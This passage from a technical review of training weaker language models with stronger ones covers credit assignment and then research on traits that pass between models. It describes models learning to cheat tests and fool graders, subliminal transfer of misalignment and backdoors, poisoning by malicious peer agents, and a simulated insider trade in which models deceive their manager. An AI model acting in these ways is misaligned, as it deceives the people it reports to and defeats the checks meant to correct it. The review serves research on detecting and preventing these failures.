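Li and colleagues compared CCPO with a shared reward on four models, each of which played both roles. In single runs, the models solved 5 to 11 more of 500 MATH problems with CCPO, a gain of 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, Qwen2.5-7B scored 57.5% with the shared reward and 45% with CCPO, while the other three models did better with CCPO. Because of the solo attempts, the models also write three texts per attempt with CCPO instead of two, and the researchers did not give the shared-reward runs extra computation to match.

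### Changing one message and running the rest again

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, object that removing an agent measures the value of its presence, whereas training requires the value of a particular message. Their method, C3, returns to the point where the agent wrote a message, inserts an alternative that the same agent sampled, and lets the rest of the team continue to the end. It repeats this several times for each alternative and averages the rewards. A message's credit is its average reward minus the average reward of the other alternatives.

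This works without bias if the written record contains everything the later agents read. If an agent also depends on something outside the record, such as a website that has changed, running it again may give a different kind of result.

The averages still need many continuations. If the variance of the reward after a message is $\sigma^2$, and C3 spreads $B$ continuations over $n$ alternatives, the noise in one credit estimate has a variance of

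$$\frac{\sigma^2 n^2}{B(n-1)}$$

For a hint and a blank with four continuations each, $n = 2$ and $B = 8$. If $\sigma^2$ is about 0.19, the variance is about 0.09 and the standard deviation about 0.3, three times the true difference of 0.1. The team would need around 150 continuations of each to reduce the standard error to half the true difference. C3 can identify a message that makes a large difference with fairly few continuations, but a slightly harmful hint remains hard to detect.

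In tests on a two-agent team, C3's rankings of alternative messages, based on four continuations, had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those of a reference that used 16. Two such references had a correlation of 0.73 with each other, while a neural network trained to predict the rewards had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. The ranking is less reliable when an early message has little effect on the final result. When the researchers split the continuations in half and ranked the opening messages using each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.64 in the two-agent team, 0.16 in a chain of three agents, and 0.01 in a chain of ten.

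C3 can nevertheless use fewer tokens than ordinary team training, because it reuses the text before each message. For each problem, the two-agent team wrote two plans and four solutions to each plan, for a total of ten messages. Eight separate attempts would have required 16. In one comparison, C3 used 120 million training tokens, while MAPPO, which relies on a predictive network, used 192 million.

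C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five runs with answers limited to 512 tokens, against 74.5% for MAGRPO, which gives every message in an attempt the same credit. But with a limit of 2,048 tokens, the model scored 88.5% before team training and 89.5% after C3. This suggests that much of C3's eight-point advantage over MAGRPO came from learning to work within a tight limit.

### Whether individual credit is worth the trouble

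*Avalon-M1* (2026) instead trains every agent on one collective advantage. It points out that on benchmarks based on the video game StarCraft, agents that shared their parameters and learned from the team reward alone did as well as agents trained with methods that estimate individual credit. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents trained on a team reward developed a division of labor.

Experiments by Ben-Gal and Tong suggest that the advantage of contribution credit over a shared reward depends on team size. Their agents were copies of Llama-3.2-3B with separate add-on weights. Each agent answered a grade-school math problem, and a *router* chose one answer to submit. In teams of three, a shared reward raised accuracy by 4.6 points and two kinds of contribution credit raised it by 3.3 and 3.4, with no clear difference among the three methods. In teams of nine, where chance variation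 in eight other agents' answers affects each agent's update, agents trained on contribution credit beat those trained on the shared reward in 24 of 30 comparisons. Agents trained on contribution credit also tolerated a learning rate at which four of ten agents trained on the shared reward collapsed.

A poor estimate of each agent's contribution can be worse than no estimate. With the smaller teams, one version of the estimate became 15 times as noisy as the shared reward late in training, because it divided by the router's probability of choosing an agent, and that probability had become very small for some agents.

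Rewarding only the agent whose answer the router submits has a different flaw. Suppose the router submits a strong agent's answer 80% of the time and a weak agent's 20% of the time, and both agents answer correctly. The team would do just as well without the strong agent, yet that agent gets 80% of the reward. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that this rule trains an agent to earn reward by being chosen, partly at its partners' expense. In a team of unequal models, the weaker one would also get few rewards to learn from.

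None of these baselines changes what the models learn from the team reward on average. To teach the weaker model something of its own, a developer has to change the reward itself. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) adds a separate reward for each role to the team reward. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) rewards the parts of a message that pass on useful information, and separately rewards the answer each agent gives in private. With rewards like these, a hint-writer could earn credit for a correct hint even if its partner then made a mistake.

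### When a team learns faster than one model

Su and Wu (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Outperform?*, ask how many training samples a team needs to come, with high probability, within $\varepsilon$ of the best reward it could reach. They assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that answers have a maximum length, that the models' parameters stay within a fixed range, and that small changes to the parameters cause only small changes in behavior. They also assume that the task divides into $K$ consecutive parts, with one agent and one reward function for each, and that the total reward is the average over the parts.

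If the parts are independent, the number of samples depends on the hardest part alone. Leaving out logarithmic terms, the bounds are

$$N_{\text{one model}} \sim \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_{\text{team}} \sim \frac{\max_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where $d$ measures how many adjustable parameters the single model has and $d_i$ does the same for agent $i$. Two agents with half the parameters each would need half as many samples, and $K$ equal agents would need $1/K$ as many.

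If the reward for one part depends on the earlier parts, errors carry over from one agent to the next, and the bound becomes

$$N_{\text{team}} \sim \frac{K^2 \sum_i d_i}{\varepsilon^2}$$

The same two agents would now need four times as many samples as the single model. To have an advantage over it, the two together could have at most a quarter of its adjustable parameters.

A developer can still treat dependent parts as independent, but this raises the bound on the number of samples the team needs. If the simplification changes the reward by at most $\eta$, the bound grows as $1/(\varepsilon - 2\eta)^2$. For a target of $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\eta = 0.025$ quadruples the bound, and $\eta$ of 0.05 or more removes the guarantee.

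Su and Wu compared a team of agents with a single model, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K. The team learned faster than the single model when the task joined several unrelated questions, but more slowly when one agent did the thinking and another the solving. Writing a hint for a partner belongs to the second case.

The theory is only a rough guide because it compares upper limits on the samples needed, and the actual numbers could be lower for either side. It also assumes that all samples come from a fixed distribution, but in joint training each agent's situation changes as its partners learn. The favorable result also relies on a separate reward for each part, which a team with one shared reward doesn't have.

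### What the weaker model can do alone afterwards

If one model only writes hints and the other always receives them, the first gets no practice finishing a solution and the second gets none working without a hint. Improving as a team therefore doesn't guarantee that either model will be better alone.

Li and colleagues tested part of this by removing the Thinker after training. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, in percent.

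| Model in both roles | Trained team | Trained Solver alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 61.0 | 56.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 53.4 | 52.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 77.6 | 76.0 |

The Solvers kept most of the team's accuracy without help. The 7-billion-parameter Solver scored about the same as the 75.5% that Zhang and colleagues report for the same model after ordinary GRPO, although the two groups used different training problems. CCPO is a favorable case, however, because it also rewards the Solver for answering alone. The Thinker gets no practice at answering alone, and its position is closer to the weaker model's in the example.

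Other methods also give their models some practice alone. In CORY, each copy regularly answers without help because the copies swap roles. In *MAPoRL* (Park, Han and colleagues, 2025), each model writes its own answer before a discussion over several turns. A verifier then scores both the final answer and the discussion, with a bonus for correcting or persuading a partner. The researchers found that training models separately was not enough to make them collaborate well, and that joint training improved the team's results even in unfamiliar subjects. These results are little evidence of how well each model performs alone. Lin and colleagues designed *Interactive Learning for LLM Reasoning* to improve independent performance by having models exchange ideas during training, and they reported better results than when each model trained alone.

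Most of the evidence on credit and laziness comes from equal models in different roles, so it applies only indirectly to a weaker model with a stronger partner. Zhang and colleagues' two agents shared weights and differed only in their prompts, as did the two roles in C3's training. Ben-Gal and Tong used copies of one model, and in the work on information rewards a single model plays every agent. When roles share a network, a lazy role may not mean that the model has lost a skill, since the same weights still do the work under the other prompt.

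Li and colleagues trained one clearly unequal pair, OLMo-3-7B with Qwen2.5-1.5B. With a shared reward, this team reached 87.2% on the MATH problems. Under the same training, two copies of the OLMo model reached 87.0% and two copies of the Qwen model 57.8%. The mixed team scored about the same with CCPO (87.0%). Replacing one of the larger models with a much smaller one did not lower the team's accuracy, so the smaller model may have contributed very little. Li and colleagues report only the pair's joint accuracy, so we can't tell whether the smaller model improved.

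## Unwanted traits that pass from the stronger model to the weaker

A weaker model can get much better at mathematics by learning from a stronger one and still fail the third condition of safety, that it picks up no unwanted traits. The verifier gives little protection because it usually checks only the final answer. The stronger model earns the same reward for solving a problem correctly as for guessing the right letter in a multiple-choice question or writing a program that returns the expected outputs without solving the problem.

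### Shortcuts that earn full reward

Suppose two models each write four answers to a programming problem, and an answer earns 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails. The weaker model's answers all fail. The stronger model's all pass, but only two solve the problem, and the other two list the outputs that the tests expect. The mean reward is 0.5, so each passing answer gets an advantage of 0.5 if advantages aren't divided by the standard deviation. Training the weaker model on this batch therefore reinforces cheating as strongly as solving the problem. The cheat may also be easier for it to learn, since listing outputs takes little programming skill.

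A few examples of cheating among the solutions a model copies can be enough to make it learn to cheat in later reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) put eight models through reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating could earn reward, and only two learned to cheat. In a second experiment, the models first copied about 15,600 solutions, of which 1.2% (fewer than 200) contained cheating. Every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Llama-3.1-8B then learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, and some replaced correct solutions with cheating.

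Copying can also pass on phrases that fool a grader. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), another language model graded science answers against a list of requirements. Some students had copied answers that a teacher wrote to meet those requirements, and others had gone through on-policy distillation. During reinforcement learning, the copying students increasingly claimed to have met the requirements without supplying the content. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged such language in 75.2% of their answers and 1.7% of the other students' answers. When the grader stopped giving credit for mere claims, the copying students' average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other students' score barely changed.

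### Honest answers that teach cheating

Removing every cheating answer may not solve the problem. *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* describes an experiment with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on programming problems that each had several test cases, one of them wrong. A program could pass them all only by treating the wrong case specially. When told to pass the tests even if that meant special treatment, the model cheated 28% of the time. The researchers then sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only honest ones, and checked the resulting 146 examples with a judge model and by hand.

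GPT-4o-mini cheated more on new problems after training on these examples without the instruction to cheat than it had before training. It cheated less when the training examples kept the instruction.

The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of this reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one of them was wrong. Training therefore strengthened both the habit of considering the cheat and the decision not to use it. The same examples also made GPT-4o cheat more. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheated less afterwards, but still more than when the researchers left the instruction in the examples.

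The experiment covers one kind of programming task, and the researchers did not test their explanation by training a model on the programs without the reasoning. But a weaker model that copies a partner's accepted solutions is in a similar position, because it trains on all of the partner's reasoning and the verifier checks only the result.

### A preference hidden in lists of numbers

In these cases, a careful reader could find the trait in the training text. Cloud and colleagues found in 2025 that a student can also pick up a trait from text with no visible connection to it, and called this *subliminal learning*.

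Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They told a teacher that it loved wolves, for example, and asked it to continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded outputs containing anything else, then trained a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining lists, without the instruction about wolves. The copy mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about its favorite animal before training, and in as many as 50.4% afterwards with Qwen's standard system prompt, the short text that tells the model what it is.

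Cloud and colleagues found that misalignment, like a harmless love of wolves, could pass from teacher to student. The student could pick it up from a misaligned teacher's number lists, code and written reasoning. They found the effect mainly when the teacher and student started from the same weights.

They also proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version runs as follows. Suppose that a small change $\delta$ to the shared starting weights gave the teacher its trait. For some prompt, let the matrix $J$ record how much each weight affects the model's output. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\delta$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

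$$\Delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J\, \delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \delta \cdot \Delta = \eta\, \|J\delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The last quantity measures how far the student moves in the teacher's direction, and it can't be negative whatever the prompt is about.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, both starting at zero, and the second also controls the strength of its preference for owls. In the teacher, the second weight has been raised to 1. The output on a number prompt is the first weight plus half the second, so the teacher outputs 0.5. A student trained by gradient descent to match that output ends with weights of 0.4 and 0.2. It has acquired a fifth of the teacher's preference for owls, although its training data never mentioned them. For a student with different starting weights, the output might instead be the first weight minus half the second. Training it to match the same 0.5 would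 give weights of 0.4 and −0.2, making its preference for owls weaker than before.

The theorem covers only one small training step and does not show how much of the trait a student will acquire. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) provides evidence that the same mechanism operates over many steps, but the evidence comes from a small network that recognizes handwritten digits.

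### The steering-vector account

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) give a more concrete explanation for language models in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, called *activations*. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a *steering vector*, to these activations can change how the model behaves, for instance by making it talk about cats.

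Blank and colleagues measured how the instruction to love an animal shifted the teacher's activations on average, and how training shifted the student's. The directions of the two shifts became more similar as training went on. When the researchers removed the direction of the teacher's shift from its activations while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference reached the student, even though the teacher still had its instruction. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of its new preference.

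This suggests how numbers can transmit a liking for cats. A steering vector for cats makes the model talk about cats, but it also has side effects on unrelated text, such as making certain numbers slightly more likely. The student's training data contains only these side effects. Learning the vector helps the student reproduce them, and also gives it the liking for cats. A vector with the same meaning has different side effects in a different model, so learning it would do little to help that model reproduce the numbers. When Blank and colleagues steered OLMo-3 with its own vectors, it got worse at predicting numbers that Qwen had written.

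The account also predicts which preferences will pass to the student. Steering Qwen towards raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs did not change its favorite animal, and students did not pick up those preferences from number lists either.

Two papers suggest that the account is incomplete. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that learned abilities and *backdoors* (behaviors that appear only in response to a trigger) can also pass subliminally, and that a steering vector can't reproduce everything that passes. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that steering no longer predicted which traits would pass once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference.

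### How easily the effect disappears

The student's preference can depend on details of training. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a method that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Its *rank* limits how complicated the change can be. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at much lower or higher ranks. Such preferences disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights, and they also depended on the system prompt. The table shows how often, in percent, models trained at rank 32 mentioned wolves.

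| System prompt in training | Tested with Qwen prompt | Tested with no prompt | Tested with ChatGPT prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to transmit behavior. But the effect is usually strongest when the system prompt matches the one used in training, as it would if a developer released the model with that same prompt. The last row also shows how a safety test could miss a trait. That model rarely mentions wolves with the Qwen prompt, but mentions them nearly every time with the ChatGPT prompt.

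Training all the weights is not a reliable defense either. Blank and colleagues found subliminal learning only with low-rank training, but Tang and colleagues produced it when they trained every weight of Pythia-160M, a model with 160 million parameters.

### Learning a trait from scores alone

In on-policy distillation, the student trains only on text it has written, so no teacher-written text can pass on a trait. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, show that misalignment still passes to the student. They trained models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to respond harmfully to one kind of request, such as for medical advice, and used them as teachers. Each student started as the original, well-behaved version of its teacher and trained on harmless prompts, while the teacher only scored the tokens the student wrote.

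The students became more strongly misaligned than students that copied the teacher's text. Changing the practice material, for instance to mathematics problems, affected how misaligned they became, while the teacher determined which kinds of request the misalignment affected most. An aligned teacher could also realign a misaligned student, so the scores can pass on good behavior too.

This is compatible with *OPD Before RL*, even though the students from on-policy distillation were the ones that behaved well there. The bad habit in that paper consisted of phrases in the teacher's answers, and those students never copied the answers. The tendency of Askin and colleagues' teachers affected the scores themselves, so keeping the teachers' text away from the students did not help.

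Tang and colleagues tested whether on-policy distillation passes on a teacher's preference for an animal. Their students continued ordinary documents, and the researchers screened out text about the animal. The preference still passed quickly. A few hundred different texts, reused many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000. This is partly because the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, including animal names that never appeared in the text. In a version that used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens at each position, leaving 43 animal-name tokens out of training removed most but not all of the effect. This explanation does not cover Askin and colleagues' result, because their students received scores only for the tokens they had written.

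### Models of different size or family

Subliminal learning can occur between models with different starting weights. Tang and colleagues found that learning from a model of a different size or family reduces the risk to a weaker model but does not eliminate it. They tested many pairs of small models, training the student in each pair on number lists from the teacher. The table shows how often a student's preference ended up stronger than that of every student in a comparison group trained on an unbiased teacher's lists, and by how many percentage points the preference rose in those cases. The first four rows are for Pythia-160M models, and "starting weights" means the random weights before any training on text.

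| Teacher and student | Students above all comparisons | Median rise | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| Different architectures (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

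The effect was usually small between different models, but some students changed a great deal. It could be much stronger in one direction than the other, because models that transmitted preferences well did not always acquire them well. Among OLMo models, sharing starting weights made little difference unless the teacher and student were the same model. All these models are tiny by current standards, so the percentages may not apply to larger ones.

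Traits can pass between model families more easily through ordinary language than through numbers. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between families through natural text, even after the researchers had filtered the text to remove them.

This suggests that, among the pairs discussed earlier, the most closely related carry the greatest risk. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-4B-Instruct have a common ancestor, as do R1-Distill-1.5B and JustRL-1.5B. Students in on-policy distillation also matched closely related teachers best, so a developer who chooses such a teacher because it teaches well may be choosing the one most likely to pass on a hidden trait. A Llama model learning from a Qwen model is less exposed to hidden signals, but it would still be exposed to a shared shortcut that is visible in the text.

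### Finding a trait without knowing what it is

A developer usually won't know which trait to look for. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to identify the trait from the training data. They prove that if an instruction gave the teacher its trait, no other instruction makes the original model better, on average, at predicting the teacher's output. In principle, a developer can recover the instruction by searching for the one that best helps the original model predict the data.

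Their method, SALVE, first finds artificial token representations that help the model predict the number lists. It then has the model put them into words and keeps the sentences that predict the lists best. Of 20 instructions recovered this way, 18 named the right animal. A related earlier method got 17 right, and seven standard prompt-search methods got none. The researchers also tested SALVE on real preference data, from which they had selected examples that made models flattering or misaligned. It worked there too, even when they searched with a different model from the one they had used to select the examples.

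SALVE sometimes found the trait in data that had not affected the student, so a positive result does not show that the student has changed. The proof also assumes that the teacher's trait came from an instruction. If a stronger model acquired its trait in training, there may be no instruction to recover.

Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, look for the trait in the student's weights instead. They have one teacher write several datasets for different tasks, train a separate copy of the student on each, and compare how the weights changed. A hidden trait should change the weights by about the same amount every time, while the changes from useful skills should vary with the task. Their method, STIFLE, therefore favors directions in which the average change is large compared with the variance.

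Suppose three datasets change the weights by 1.1, 0.8 and 1.1 in the direction of the trait, and by 2, 4 and 6 in the direction of a skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill. But the variances are 0.02 and 2.67, so dividing each average by its variance gives 50 for the trait and 1.5 for the skill, which makes the trait stand out.

The researchers then exaggerate the change in this direction until the trait shows up in the model's answers, and remove the change if they don't want the trait. In tests on animal preferences, removing it suppressed the trait with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. But the method always returns a direction, whether or not there is a hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret the result. The method would also miss a trait that affects some datasets much more than others.

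### Conduct after distillation

*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes in the behavior of widely used models by comparing ordinary instruction-tuned models with reasoning models. The reasoning models were made by distillation from a stronger teacher, by GRPO, or by supervised training on written reasoning, which is also a form of solution copying. The table gives averages in percent. The first three rows are for prompts that were not designed to provoke bad behavior.

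| Behavior | Instruction-tuned | Distilled | GRPO | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers | 4.91 | 10.50 | 14.40 | 4.46 |
| Toxicity score | 17.72 | 20.28 | 31.37 | 41.93 |
| Refusing ordinary ethical questions | 0.52 | 32.00 | 15.77 | 82.73 |
| Declining questions about events after training | 24.52 | 8.15 | 16.66 | 77.39 |

The distilled models gave stereotyped answers about twice as often as the instruction-tuned ones. They were also much more likely to refuse harmless ethical questions, and more likely to answer questions about events they could not know about.

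The distilled models protected privacy better than the instruction-tuned models, however. The researchers put personal details in the prompt and asked the models to reveal them. When the prompt also contained three examples of disclosure, the instruction-tuned models leaked details 96.53% of the time and the distilled models 49.70%. With three examples of refusal instead, the rates were 22.36% and 5.12%. Without examples, the difference was small (86.30% against 81.47%).

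These figures do not show how much of the change came from the teacher. DeepSeek made one of the distilled models, R1-Distill-1.5B, from a mathematics base model, but the comparison is with an instruction-tuned model. Some differences may therefore reflect instruction training that the distilled model never had. The GRPO group includes DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, which started as R1-Distill-1.5B and so had already learned from a stronger teacher, which means the group does not isolate the effect of training alone. A better test would train two copies of the same model, one with the teacher and one alone, and measure both before and after.

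### Poisoned data and malicious peers

So far, nobody has been trying to fool the developer's checks. An attacker could fool them without writing anything suspicious. Hu and colleagues made models flattering or misaligned just by choosing which examples to keep from existing preference data.

Mixing in clean data does not reliably prevent unwanted traits from passing to the weaker model. In *Countdown-Code*, almost 99% of the copied solutions were honest, but the few dishonest ones still led most of the larger models to cheat later.

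Ordinary GRPO is less exposed to this kind of attack. The model writes its own answers and a fixed rule scores them, so an attacker has no outside preference data to corrupt (*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, 2026). A model that also trains on a partner's answers loses part of this protection.

*Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) demonstrated the danger in shared training. Four models exchanged answers to mathematics or programming problems, and one was malicious. Its answers earned full reward but also contained unwanted content. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so the honest models learned this content along with the solution. In one test, they learned to add an irrelevant phrase to almost all their answers within 40 rounds. In others, they learned false arithmetic, used unwanted outside code in over half their programs, or wrote answers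 more than twice as long as necessary.

The researchers tried two defenses. The first checks how likely the receiving model would have been to write the answer, and the second has another language model judge it. These defenses stopped up to 100% of the attacks that inserted bad content. Neither stopped the needlessly long answers, because those answers were correct and looked like honest ones. A limit on length helps, but the right limit depends on the task.

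Blagoev and colleagues note that the first defense mainly suits groups of identical models. A weaker model often assigns low probability to an honest partner's answers too, especially when they contain steps it hasn't learned, so a strict check could discard the most useful answers. A group of unequal models therefore depends more on the judge.

### How much applies to joint reinforcement learning

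Of the experiments above, only the one with malicious peers used joint reinforcement learning, and its attackers did not hide the unwanted content. The evidence for the transfer of hidden traits comes from distillation and other supervised training. The main experiments on sharing between unequal models measured accuracy and sometimes the variety or wording of answers, but did not test for hidden preferences or misalignment.

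In the earlier example of naive pooling, every answer from the stronger model received an extra advantage of 0.3. This in effect trains the weaker model to copy the stronger one, so a hidden trait could probably pass in the same way. Exact importance ratios would prevent this on average, but practical methods, including HACPO, clip or replace them.

Sharing only rewards should be the safest method. It changes only the baseline, so a partner's hidden preference has almost no way to reach the learner. Rescuing failed problems carries an intermediate risk. The learner copies little text, but it copies whole solutions, and even a few bad ones could affect later training.

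### A smaller teacher that makes a stronger model more honest

A weaker model can also improve a stronger one's behavior. Onyame, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Agents Collude* with a simulated investment job. The model receives a confidential tip about a merger, decides whether to trade on it, reports to its manager and then answers a direct question about what it knew. The researchers counted how often it made the trade, hid the reason and kept up the deception when questioned.

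To reduce this, they trained the smaller model in each of three model families on general examples of honesty, none of them about trading. They gave the larger models the same training, then used on-policy distillation with the smaller model as the teacher. For example, Llama-3.1-8B taught a 70-billion-parameter model. The table shows the share of all runs that had persistent deception, averaged over seven models.

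| Setting | Before | After honesty training | After distillation as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 31% | 16% | 6% |
| Team of three agents | 62% | 30% | 15% |

The students kept most of their ability. The largest loss on three standard benchmarks was 3.19 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school mathematics. JustRL-1.5B, by contrast, lost its earlier gains when a weaker teacher scored its work on mathematics problems. The honesty-trained teachers scored only answers to prompts about honesty, so training probably pushed the students less toward the teachers' weaker mathematics.

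Three of the seven students learned from honesty-trained versions of themselves, so a weaker model taught a stronger one in only four cases. Persistent deception fell in all four, but Onyame and colleagues did not compare distillation with a further round of ordinary honesty training, so it is unclear how much the teacher added. Distillation did not help in every condition. When a team of Llama-3.1-8B agents worked in sequence and faced a high risk of being caught, the rate of improper trades rose from 15% after honesty training to 20% after distillation, though it stayed below its original level.

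All the teachers were closely related to their students, and the researchers tested them on a single simulated task with an automated judge. The developer must also know which behavior to correct and have examples of the alternative, so the method can't directly fix a trait nobody has noticed.
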